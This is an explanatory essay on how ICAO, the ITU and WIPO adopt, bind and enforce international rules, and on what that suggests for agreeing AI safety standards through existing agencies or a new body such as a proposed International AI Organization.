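# What ICAO, the ITU and WIPO show about agreeing AI safety rules between countries

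## What the three bodies are and what kinds of rules they make

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) are specialized agencies of the United Nations. Almost every state belongs to them, and governments use them to agree technical rules on aircraft and airports, on telecommunications and radio frequencies, and on patents, trademarks and copyright. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no comparable body. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether AI safety rules should come from existing agencies, a new global organization, or smaller groups of countries and national law. ICAO comes up often in that debate. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which includes case studies by outside experts, begins its five institutional comparisons with ICAO.

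Countries recognize each other's safety certificates for aircraft, but AI has no equivalent system. For example, an aircraft on the Brazilian register carries a Brazilian certificate of airworthiness. Under Article 33 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, Japan and all the other parties must recognize that certificate as valid if Brazil issued it under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Japan therefore does not certify the aircraft a second time. A scheduled international service still needs permission from the state it flies into, under Article 6.

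An AI model has no such paper. If a government institute tests a model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, no worldwide treaty obliges other countries to accept the result. Existing arrangements are looser. In April 2024, as Microsoft notes, the British and American AI safety institutes announced a memorandum of understanding to work together on research, standards and testing, which is much weaker than a duty to accept each other's findings.

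Harmonization means making different countries' technical or legal rules the same or compatible. Making them the same is more demanding. In Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, states agreed to seek the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules. By contrast, Microsoft wants "regulatory interoperability" for AI, meaning national policies that may differ but work together across borders.

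An AI safety standard is a stated requirement for testing, limiting, securing or overseeing an AI system to prevent serious harm. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of what one could contain: training methods that restrict a model's dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before training or release, safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), and monitoring after release. Engineers could write some of these as technical procedures, much like those for testing a wing. Others could delay a product or keep it off the market, and countries' interests are more likely to differ over those.

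### ICAO and the annexes to the Chicago Convention

Governments concluded the Chicago Convention on 7 December 1944, and it entered into force on 4 April 1947. It contains some rules itself, such as that every state has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and it created ICAO to write more. ICAO has 193 member states, according to its July 2026 news release *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes extraordinary assembly*. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, which decides most questions by a majority of the votes cast.

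The Assembly elects a Council every three years to adopt the technical rules. Under Article 50, it must give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, to those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and to the major regions of the world. The Council had 21 seats in 1944 and 36 until recently; an amendment that took effect on 12 June 2026 raised the number to 40. Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia won the new seats that November, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) lists the United States, China, India, France and the United Kingdom as members, but not Russia.

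A new ICAO standard starts as a proposal from an expert group. The Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical specialists whom the Council appoints from states' nominees, reviews the proposal and sends it to governments and industry for comment. According to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, the Commission then adjusts the text and sends the Council a final recommendation with an impact assessment and an implementation plan. The process typically takes about two years.

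Under Article 90, the Council adopts a rule by a two-thirds vote, which now means 27 of its 40 members. The Council then submits the rule to every member state, and it takes effect within three months, or a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval first. With 193 members, that would take 97 objections. So 27 governments can adopt a rule for every member state, subject to those objections, and a government that does nothing helps it take effect. Changing the Convention itself is much harder because an amendment needs approval by two-thirds of the Assembly and then ratification by at least two-thirds of the member states. The 2016 protocol that enlarged the Council took ten years to enter into force.

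ICAO says it manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the Convention, together with six sets of air navigation procedures. They cover subjects from pilot licensing to chart drawing, and the Council adds more as the technology changes. Article 8 of the Convention, agreed in 1944, bars aircraft from flying without a pilot over another state's territory unless that state gives special authorization. The Council has since adopted standards for certifying remotely piloted aircraft and the stations from which their pilots fly them. According to Freight News, these standards apply from 26 November 2026. They give states a common basis for the certificates, but special authorization remains a separate requirement.

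An ICAO standard is a rule in an annex that states must either follow or formally declare they do not follow. This declaration is called filing a difference. Under Article 38, a state may file one without anyone's approval, either because it finds compliance impracticable or because it "deems it necessary" to have a different rule. It must notify ICAO immediately, or within sixty days if the Council has amended an existing standard, and the Council must then inform all other states.

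A state that departs from a standard can still face consequences. Under Article 33, other states must recognize its certificates only if the requirements behind them meet the ICAO minimum. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that fell short of an international airworthiness standard when its state certified it must carry a complete list of the shortcomings with its certificate, and it may fly internationally only with the permission of the states whose territory it enters. The penalty therefore usually comes from other states, each of which decides for itself which aircraft to admit. A state cannot rely on a national difference over the high seas, where the rules made under the Convention apply.

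The formal penalties are rarer and heavier. If negotiation fails, any state involved in a dispute can take it to the Council, whose members may not vote on their own cases. States can appeal the Council's decision to an arbitral tribunal or to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. After a final decision, Article 87 requires every member state to bar an airline that does not comply from its airspace, and Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend the voting power of a state in default. Neither article lets ICAO itself ground an aircraft or fine a government, although ICAO does audit how well states oversee their own aviation.

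### The ITU's regulations and Recommendations

The ITU is the oldest of the three bodies. States founded it in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, and its present Constitution dates from 1992 and took effect on 1 July 1994, according to *Constitution and Convention of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)*, an entry in LegaCarta, a database of trade-related treaties. The ITU had 194 member states in November 2026, according to *ITU meeting in Qatar to address digital opportunities and challenges* (O'Grady, 2026). The Constitution gives each member state one vote at the ITU's world conferences, in its sector assemblies and in its technical study groups. A state loses that vote while it owes at least two years' contributions.

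The ITU's highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, where member states meet every four years to set the organization's mandate, approve its strategic plan and elect its leaders. The conference can amend the Constitution if two-thirds of the accredited delegations with a vote agree. In practice, delegations try to avoid voting. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the 179 states at the November 2026 conference settled its outcomes by consensus.

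Two sets of rules made through the ITU bind its members in addition to the founding treaties. One set, the Radio Regulations, allots radio frequencies and governs satellite orbits. A world radiocommunication conference, which normally meets every three to four years, can revise it. Between conferences, ITU staff follow procedures approved by the Radio Regulations Board to register the frequencies that states assign to their own stations. The Board's members are specialists whom the Plenipotentiary Conference elects as individuals. They serve as "custodians of an international public trust", in the words of the Constitution, and must stay out of decisions that directly concern their own governments.

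The International Telecommunication Regulations are a separate treaty on telecommunication services between countries. Governments revise them at a different meeting, the world conference on international telecommunications, for which the Constitution sets no regular interval. The 2012 revision left the members divided.

States consent to revisions of both sets of regulations in the same way, and the process is more complicated than ICAO's. A revision enters into force on a fixed date for the states that have notified their consent by then. A state that signed at the conference but has not yet given notice applies the revision provisionally from that date, unless it objected to doing so when it signed. If it still has not notified a decision 36 months after that date, it is treated as having consented. Any state can also attach a reservation when it signs, excluding a provision it does not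 accept. A state that neither signs nor consents remains under the earlier version, so two members can be subject to different versions of the same treaty for years.

Most of the ITU's technical output consists of Recommendations, which are voluntary technical standards. Its radio and standardization sectors both issue them. Under Article 17 of the ITU Constitution, the standardization sector does so to standardize telecommunications worldwide. Companies and other organizations can join a sector as members and take part in adopting Recommendations, whereas only states vote at world conferences. Article 4 does not include Recommendations among the instruments it makes binding. A manufacturer follows one because its equipment has to connect with everybody else's, or because a national regulator or a customer has written it into a licence or a contract.

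The ITU itself does little when a member breaches the binding regulations. Under Article 39 of its Constitution, members agree to inform and assist one another about infringements, and under Article 56 they may settle disputes by negotiation, through diplomatic channels or by any other method they agree on. The Constitution has no equivalent of ICAO's rule suspending the vote of a state in default. A member loses its vote only for unpaid dues or for failing to ratify the founding treaties.

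### WIPO and its separate treaties

WIPO was established in 1967 (Manchester Times, *Singapore's Tang gets second term at UN's patent agency*), but several of the agreements it administers are much older. WIPO (2025) counted 194 member states and 28 treaties, including its own founding convention, and most of the treaties have their own decision-making body. The members of the Paris Union, which deals with patents, trademarks and other industrial property, meet in one assembly. Members of the Berne Union, which deals with copyright, meet in another, and members of the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor seek protection in many countries through one international application, meet in a third. The assemblies hold annual joint sessions under a common agenda, but a state has a say only in the unions it has joined. Even WIPO's central bodies differ slightly in membership, with 189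 states in the General Assembly and 194 in the Conference, according to a list WIPO published.

WIPO's members generally need a new treaty to make a significant new rule. A standing committee of states works on a draft, sometimes for many years. If the draft seems ready, governments convene a diplomatic conference to finish negotiating the text and adopt it. Each state then decides whether to ratify or accede, and the treaty binds only those that do. A state that signs the final text may still not join. WIPO has no procedure like ICAO's, in which a two-thirds vote in a council produces a rule for members that did not take part in the vote.

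Details can be changed more quickly. Some WIPO treaties have regulations attached that cover forms, deadlines and procedures, and the assembly of the states party to the treaty can change these without a new round of ratifications. Moldova's intellectual property agency reported that the July 2026 assemblies approved amendments to the regulations under the Patent Cooperation Treaty and under the Madrid Protocol, through which firms register trademarks in several countries at once (AGEPI, 2026). The amendments adjust how these systems run, and members had already chosen to share them.

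Each state has one vote in WIPO's assemblies, but by custom states seek consensus, which means going ahead when nobody formally objects. WIPO's committees also seek consensus. For example, the European Union said in a statement to WIPO that the 2026 and 2027 mandate of the long-running committee on genetic resources, traditional knowledge and folklore had gone to the assembly on a consensus recommendation. Consensus prevents a minority from being outvoted and makes participating states more likely to ratify later, but it also lets a few determined governments hold up a text that most others would accept.

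WIPO has no penalty of its own for breaches, and what happens after one depends on the treaty. The Paris and Berne conventions let a party take an unresolved dispute to the International Court of Justice, unless the other side has declared that it does not accept this.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | How states adopt it | Whom it binds | How a state opts out | What follows a breach |
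|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard | Two-thirds of the Council vote for it; it takes effect unless a majority of all members disapprove | All ICAO members, except those that have filed a difference | It files a difference under Article 38 | Other states may refuse its certificates; the Council can rule on a dispute; a state in default loses its vote |
| Radio Regulations | A world radiocommunication conference revises them, normally every three to four years | ITU members; a revision binds those that consent, including signatories that stay silent for 36 months | It enters a reservation at signature, or withholds consent to the revision | Members inform and assist one another and negotiate; the ITU Constitution has no penalty |
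| International Telecommunication Regulations | A world conference on international telecommunications revises them, at no fixed interval | As for the Radio Regulations | As for the Radio Regulations | As for the Radio Regulations |
| ITU Recommendation | Members of an ITU sector adopt it, with companies taking part | Nobody, unless national law or a contract makes it compulsory | It does not use it | Nothing under ITU rules |
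| WIPO treaty | A diplomatic conference adopts the text; each state then decides on ratification | Only the states that ratify or accede | It stays out, or enters a reservation where the treaty allows one | It depends on the treaty; some allow a case before the International Court of Justice |
| Regulations under a WIPO treaty | The assembly of that treaty's members amends them | All parties to that treaty | It uses an exception in the rules if there is one, or leaves the treaty | As for the treaty |

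Every binding instrument in the table has an exit, so the label "binding" is not very informative by itself. The instruments differ more in what happens to a government that does nothing, whether from reluctance or inattention. At ICAO, a new aviation standard applies to it. At the ITU, a revision applies to it only if it signed at the conference, and becomes final for it only after three years. At WIPO, it stays outside a new intellectual property treaty.

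Aviation and radio law also largely exempt the armed forces. Governments gave up some control over airlines and broadcasters but kept it where they thought their security was at stake. The Chicago Convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft, although governments must have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for these aircraft. Members of the ITU keep "entire freedom" over military radio installations, which need to observe the rules on distress calls and interference only "so far as possible".

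### Which rules need enforcement

Whether an easy exit damages a rule depends on what a state would gain by taking the exit. Three simple cases, each with two countries, A and B, show the possibilities. The numbers are invented. The first number in each pair is what A receives, the second is what B receives, and higher is better.

| Choice facing each country | Both choose option 1 | Both choose option 2 | A chooses 1, B chooses 2 | A chooses 2, B chooses 1 |
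|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress channel: channel 1 or channel 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Test method: A's (1) or B's (2) | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| AI model: test before release (1) or skip the test (2) | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

The choice of a distress channel is a coordination problem: all sides gain from following the same rule, and none gains by breaking it once it is set. Ships from both countries need to hear each other, but it does not matter which channel they use. If one country moved away from the agreed channel, its payoff would drop from 3 to 0. Such a rule can be voluntary, since a country that breaks it is the first to suffer. It needs a meeting, a published text and perhaps some technical help for countries that lack the equipment.

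Choosing a test method is a distributional conflict, a dispute over which shared rule to choose, because each option favours a different side. Suppose country A's laboratories already use A's method and country B's use B's. Both countries would rather share one method than have two, but A gets 4 if the shared method is its own and only 2 if it is B's. Once they have settled on A's method, B does better by following it, with 2, than by going its own way, with 0. The main difficulties are therefore deadlock before an agreement and the loser's temptation to reopen the question in another organization where it has more support, rather than enforcement.

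With these numbers, safety testing is a cooperation problem, in which all sides gain from a rule but each gains more by breaking it while the others comply. If both countries make their companies test before release, each gets 3. If B tests and A skips testing, A's companies reach the market first, so A gets 4 and B gets 0. If B also skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Each country therefore has a reason to skip whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 instead of 3.

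This is the case where one would expect a rule to need enforcement. A country gains exactly 1 by skipping the test, whatever the other does, so the expected penalty must be at least 1 to remove the temptation. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, so the penalty must be at least 2 if inspectors would catch half of all breaches, and at least 10 if they would catch one in ten. Weak inspection therefore requires penalties that few governments would accept in advance.

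Countries that deal with each other over many years may manage without a formal penalty. Suppose that B tests as long as A does, and stops for good once it learns that A has skipped. If A skips, it gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later round, when it gets 1 instead of 3. A therefore has no reason to skip as long as it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat works only if B can find out what A did, so the countries need monitoring even if punishment is informal. The threat also fails if A believes that one early lead in AI would settle the contest, because A would then expect no later rounds in which B could punish it.

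Ho and colleagues reach a similar division in a table that matches the aims of international AI governance with the functions each aim requires. For harmonizing regulation, they marked standard-setting and help with implementation as needed, and compliance monitoring as not needed. They marked monitoring as needed for managing geopolitical risk, and as "Maybe" for ensuring safe development and use, the aim closest to an AI safety standard. These entries are expert judgements that the paper does not test against cases. The "Maybe" is still reasonable, because a single standard can contain more than one kind of problem. A common format for reporting test results poses a problem similar to the distress channel's. Choosing one test for the whole world divides countries, because each favours the methods its companies already use. Holding back a profitable model that fails the test means giving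 up revenue, and a rival may not do the same. Ho and colleagues observed that opponents of AI regulation were already using arguments about national competitiveness in 2023, and they thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult.

Governments can also change the payoffs, which is roughly what Article 33 of the Chicago Convention does for airworthiness. Suppose that a country that tests its AI models shuts out models from a country that doesn't, and that losing this market lowers the excluded country's payoff by 2. A country that skips testing while the other tests now gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by testing too. If neither tests, neither shuts the other out and each still gets 1, while a country that tested alone would get 0. Each country then does best by doing what it expects the other to do. This turns the cooperation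 problem into a coordination problem, provided that each country can tell whether the other has tested.

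## The case for giving AI standards to existing bodies

Countries cannot shut out untested AI models until they agree on what counts as a test. One view is that existing international organizations should write such rules, since they already have members, staff and expert committees. The fullest official statement of this view is the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). More than 40 UN bodies prepared it, led by the ITU and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. They counted over 50 existing laws and other instruments that apply to AI or to related subjects such as copyright and cybersecurity. They called it "crucial" to build on what the UN already does, and warned that states make new international law more slowly than the technology develops.

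Nabil, who directs technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the UN should start AI work inside its present agencies instead of creating a global one. Lynch reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (2024) that the American government, in a confidential paper in April 2024, also questioned the need for new UN institutions on AI and wanted the UN to strengthen existing efforts.

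These supporters may have different motives. UN agencies stand to gain work and money if governments follow their advice. A government may prefer existing bodies because they can start sooner, or because it wants to keep the UN's role in AI small.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) distinguishes two positions. Some lawyers hold that existing international law already covers AI, so states only need to apply it. Others accept that the law has gaps and want bodies such as ICAO and the ITU to adapt and fill them. Proposals for AI safety standards mostly take the second position, because writing rules for testing AI models would be new work for an aviation or telecommunications agency.

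### Members, staff and a charter already in place

ICAO, the ITU and WIPO each have about as many members as the UN. By contrast, heise online's *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform* reports that 118 UN members, a majority, take part in none of the AI instruments that industrialized countries and leading AI states have developed.

Wide membership matters for safety as well as fairness. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that a company can offer a model on another continent within seconds, and that developers gravitate towards the country with the weakest rules. A standard that covers almost every state leaves developers fewer countries with weak rules to choose from.

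It also makes strict rules harder to agree on. Nabil cites a non-binding 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight others, including China and Israel, abstained. Nabil expects vaguer AI risks to divide governments even more, so he recommends voluntary frameworks, with a larger role for the ITU in technical standards. This is a modest case for using existing bodies, because voluntary standards would do little where countries gain by breaking them.

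A standing organization can start work quickly because countries don't have to negotiate and ratify a new charter first. The ITU has a fast-track procedure that can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination. It can also bring many countries together. Its AI summit and a related forum in July 2026 drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). At the November 2026 conference in Doha, member states made AI one of the ITU's priorities for the next four years. According to Gibson, they agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills.

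Maas and Villalobos think this advantage has grown. States increasingly extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Maas and Villalobos warn that people who cite decades-old treaty organizations when proposing new ones often underestimate these changes, but they still devote their review to new institutions, which they think might respond better to the novelty and stakes of advanced AI.

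An existing charter saves time only for work it already covers. ICAO's convention covers civil aviation, and amending it to include chatbots might be no faster than founding a new organization, judging by how long it took to enlarge ICAO's Council. The ITU's remit is broader, because so much other technology depends on telecommunications, but its members disagree about how far it extends. Before the Doha conference, they were divided over the ITU's role in governing the internet, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

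Trust is harder to measure. Doreen Bogdan-Martin won a second term as the ITU's Secretary-General in Doha with 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. The result suggests that governments are content with how she runs the organization, but it is much weaker evidence that they would let the ITU judge their AI companies. Bogdan-Martin herself told the conference that emerging technologies are advancing faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026).

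### Authority from expertise

Another argument is based on why states follow technical bodies, and Huang describes a tradition in which authority comes from expertise. In some fields, safety and compatibility depend more on agreement among practitioners than on bargaining between diplomats. Radio engineers, for example, can work out whether two transmitters will interfere, and the answer doesn't depend on what governments want. Governments therefore have a reason to accept specialists' recommendations in these fields, even if nobody will punish them for refusing. Huang thinks AI governance is one of these fields.

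Huang gives ICAO and the ITU as examples. In Huang's view, ICAO has a culture of compliance because states can see the differences that others file, and ITU Recommendations gain authority when national regulators adopt them.

The ICAO example is weaker than it looks because countries that stay silent are counted as accepting its standards, so near-universal adoption on paper is little evidence of what national inspectors do. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination provides better evidence when it reports that many countries refer to ICAO's standards in their own laws as minimum requirements.

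The argument also depends on an organization having the right experts. Nabil concedes that a handful of countries and companies have most of the advanced AI expertise, and says UN agencies must invest in their own. The agencies' white paper makes the same recommendation. The ITU can partly make up the shortage by drawing on more than 1,000 members from business, universities and civil society, whereas ICAO has no such members.

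Some questions in a safety standard are about how much risk is acceptable, which is not a technical matter. For example, specialists can measure how much a model helps a beginner with a dangerous laboratory procedure, but someone still has to decide how much help is too much. The white paper acknowledges that countries still differ over safety thresholds for AI, and notes that agreement on aviation safety took several decades of coordination.

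This lack of agreement limits what an existing body could do soon. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, examined 17 mechanisms, including ICAO, as possible models for AI. They concluded that the UN should put research, risk monitoring and coordination first, and that other functions need more consensus before anyone can establish them effectively. They also criticized the UN's advisory body on AI for citing existing institutions in its interim report without analysing how well these would work for AI.

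Huang values technical bodies but does not want to leave AI to them, because they "can recommend but cannot compel". Instead, the article proposes putting expert committees inside a new treaty organization. This objection applies more to the ITU's voluntary Recommendations than to ICAO's standards.

### What the three bodies do on AI now

The ITU has published far more on AI than ICAO or WIPO. In 2024 it had published over 100 AI standards and had 120 in development. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) puts the total at over 470 by March 2026, although this figure also includes related publications. The same report, written for the ITU's Council, mentions a request for more money for AI work.

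The ITU does some of this work through the World Standards Cooperation, its partnership with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write voluntary standards for many industries. A shared database lists over 800 AI standards and technical publications from the ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. The partners' work on authenticating images, sound and video has produced two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. Their second AI standards summit, in December 2025, adopted a joint declaration, the Seoul Statement.

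The table sorts the three bodies' AI work by how it relates to frontier AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

| Body and field | AI work | Bearing on frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| ITU: networks | Running and testing networks, predicting call quality, comparing generative AI systems for telecoms | None directly; it concerns AI inside telecoms |
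| ITU: radio | Monitoring the spectrum, predicting how radio waves travel, making broadcasts | None directly; it concerns AI inside radio |
| ITU: environment and cities | Measuring AI's environmental impact, using AI in city services | None directly |
| ITU: multimedia | Compressing images, AI in robots and other physical systems, detecting deepfakes | Slight; deepfakes are one misuse of general-purpose models |
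| ITU: security | Threats to AI agents, and ways to identify and trust them | Partial; the closest of the three bodies' work |
| ICAO | How AI safety relates to the Chicago Convention | Limited to aviation |
| WIPO | Copyright in training data, patents on inventions made with AI | Concerns frontier models, but not their safety |

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as booking travel or changing software. An identity standard could help a bank identify whose agent is making a payment, or investigators trace an agent that caused damage. It could not show whether the model behind the agent can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the developer has protected the model from theft. The ITU's academic advisers are also preparing a report that covers artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual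 tasks, but the report is a study and sets no requirements.

The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional telecommunications organization, has drafted a new resolution on ITU standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies). The resolution would make safety a more explicit part of the ITU's standards work. APT's *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector* names a Chinese delegate as the lead contact, with others from India, Malaysia and Iran assisting. China and India are rivals in much else, so this is some evidence that a body with wide membership can get rivals to work together on AI.

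How far the proposal would extend the ITU's work depends on what "ICTs" means. On a narrow reading, the term covers AI that routes calls or manages mobile phone masts. A broad reading could include frontier models that have nothing to do with telephone networks, because almost every AI model runs on information technology.

Much of the ITU's other AI work aims to help countries use the technology. For example, a resolution proposed by Egypt and since adopted directs the ITU's development sector to provide technical assistance and training, mainly to developing countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

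ICAO was at an earlier stage in 2024, when the white paper reported only that it was discussing AI safety and how this relates to the Chicago Convention. An aircraft manufacturer might want a neural network to recognize the runway in fog, or an air traffic service might want one to suggest the spacing between arriving aircraft. Engineers train such software on examples instead of writing every rule themselves, so a regulator has to decide how much testing is enough. An ICAO standard for this testing could prevent crashes, but it would not cover a chatbot made by the same company.

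The questions at WIPO are about ownership, and settling them would not necessarily make any model safer. Developers train large language models on copyrighted books, pictures and music, and the white paper lists the Berne Convention among the treaties relevant to this practice. In patent law, it is uncertain whether an inventor can patent something developed jointly with an AI system. An inventor must also disclose how an invention works to get a patent, which is difficult if part of the invention is a model that nobody can fully explain.

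### An agency for each sector

If the three bodies know their own fields best, each could regulate AI in its own field and leave the rest to others. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination makes a case for this sectoral approach, arguing that governments agree more easily on something specific. It cites the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer and the World Health Organization's (WHO) tobacco convention. Negotiators could discuss replacing particular chemicals in refrigerators or banning smoking in public places. Targeted agreements on AI might likewise bring "small but material wins" sooner than one agreement on everything.

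Nabil reaches a similar position by comparing risks. Autonomous weapons are an arms control issue, facial recognition is a human rights issue, and poorer countries' lack of AI is a development issue. Each field already has its own officials, laws and institutions, and a single AI agency would have to learn all three fields.

The two treaties are good evidence for narrow agreements, but not for dividing AI by sector. The Montreal Protocol phased out the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, whichever industry used them. An equivalent rule for AI would apply to a dangerous model before anyone put it into an aircraft or a telephone network. It could still be narrow, for instance by covering only models that can help make biological weapons.

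General-purpose models are the hardest test for the sectoral approach. An airline might use a model to plan maintenance, a telephone company might use the same model to answer customers and a hospital might use it to summarize patients' records, while millions of people use it at home. ICAO could set requirements for the airline, the ITU for the telephone company and the WHO for the hospital. The three bodies could sensibly require different levels of accuracy, because a mistake in a phone bill is less serious than one in a patient's record.

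None of these bodies would be responsible for someone at home who asks the model how to attack a power grid. Sectoral rules would also fail to cover thieves who copied the model from its developer's computers, or a developer that used a dangerous model only in its own laboratory. The white paper acknowledges part of this problem, warning that market forces may not be enough to produce standards for basic research and other systems that are far from being sold.

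The white paper supports globally coordinated minimum safety standards and certification, especially for high-risk AI, and expects agencies to work together on general-purpose models. It uses cybersecurity as a precedent because several UN bodies share that work: the ITU helps countries set up teams that respond to computer attacks, the drugs and crime office handles cybercrime, the human rights bodies deal with effects on rights, and the disarmament office covers the use of digital technologies between states.

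This is a better precedent than the ozone treaty, since the agencies divide the work by type of problem rather than by industry. But none of them certifies software before release, which a frontier AI standard might require. If several agencies had to approve the same model, they would either repeat each other's tests after every update or need one body whose results they all accepted. Such a body could test the model itself, while ICAO and the others added requirements for their own fields. According to the white paper, the UN still has to consider its role in addressing existential risks from AI, including human extinction, and complex AI-driven attacks on states.

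## The case for a new global AI body

Someone has to write safety requirements for general-purpose models and check whether countries apply them, and supporters of a new organization argue that no existing one has this mandate. Neither ICAO nor the ITU, for example, can order a developer to keep a dangerous model off the market. In 2023, Ho and colleagues reviewed what international bodies were doing about AI. Several were trying to build agreement on its benefits and risks, including the ITU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. ISO and the IEC had begun to write standards, but there was little help for governments that wanted to apply standards, and little oversight or certification.

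The founders of a new organization could design it around the countries and companies that build frontier AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests borrowing from the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reserves seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. The new organization could also recruit from the few companies that employ most of the people able to write technical standards for frontier AI. Its charter could let it certify that a country regulates its AI developers properly, a power that neither ICAO nor the ITU has.

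Founding an organization may take less time than one would expect. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month. They want governments to agree on the structure of an AI organization within six months of a summit and to develop the standards separately. They concede that negotiations often take much longer when groups of countries have different interests. Even the Chicago Convention took another 28 months to enter into force.

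### Four jobs for an international body

Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. They leave open whether governments should found new organizations for these jobs or adapt existing ones.

| Institution | What it would do | What it resembles | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on benefits and risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to draw on; political pressure on the experts |
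| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance | ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology; deciding which systems to cover |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Spreading dangerous technology; recipients' lack of training and infrastructure |
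| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers computing power and advanced models | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from those companies |

The governance organization is the closest to an ICAO for AI. Its monitoring could range from asking states to report on themselves, as the Paris Agreement on climate change does, to auditing national regulators, to inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect states to find agreement harder as the monitoring becomes more intrusive.

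The other three institutions could support it. For example, the collaborative could offer its AI only to countries that accept the safety rules, which would give countries without leading developers a reason to join. It could also use its models to fix weaknesses in the software that runs power grids. But a model that can find those weaknesses can also help someone exploit them, so the collaborative would have to guard its best models closely while giving many countries a share in them.

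The commission looks easier to set up because it would not regulate anybody. Ho and colleagues think it would be worthwhile in most circumstances, but they doubt that a commission with broad political representation could reach a scientific consensus. For comparison, 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment using 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was much thinner in 2023, and experts would have had no established scientific field to rely on when resisting pressure from the governments that nominated them.

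### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues provide the most developed design for a governance organization, the International AI Organization (IAIO). Ho is one of the twelve authors, and two others worked at Microsoft. The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, meaning all AI except what states build directly for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. One reason for this limit is that companies do most of the cutting-edge work. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the American government about $3 billion. The other reason is that arms control is slow and often fails, and Trager and colleagues do not want civilian rules to wait for it.

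The IAIO would start by setting standards for national regulators. In the example that Trager and colleagues give, each country would have to license three things:

- **Frontier models.** A developer would need a licence to train or release a model that takes more than, say, 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. It would describe the training method, data and hardware in advance, and the company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.
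- **AI companies.** A company that trains models above some level of computing power would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres.** An operator with more than about 1,000 specialized chips would have to account for its chips, report customers who train frontier models and refuse service to unlicensed companies.

The data centre licence backs up the other two, because a developer that avoided its regulator would struggle to rent enough computing power. The figures would need regular revision, because Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take about 10^23 in 2027, well below the threshold.

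The next step is jurisdictional certification, in which an international body finds that a country's regulatory system, rather than a single firm or product, meets a standard. IAIO staff would check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them, but would not normally examine the models. A country that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

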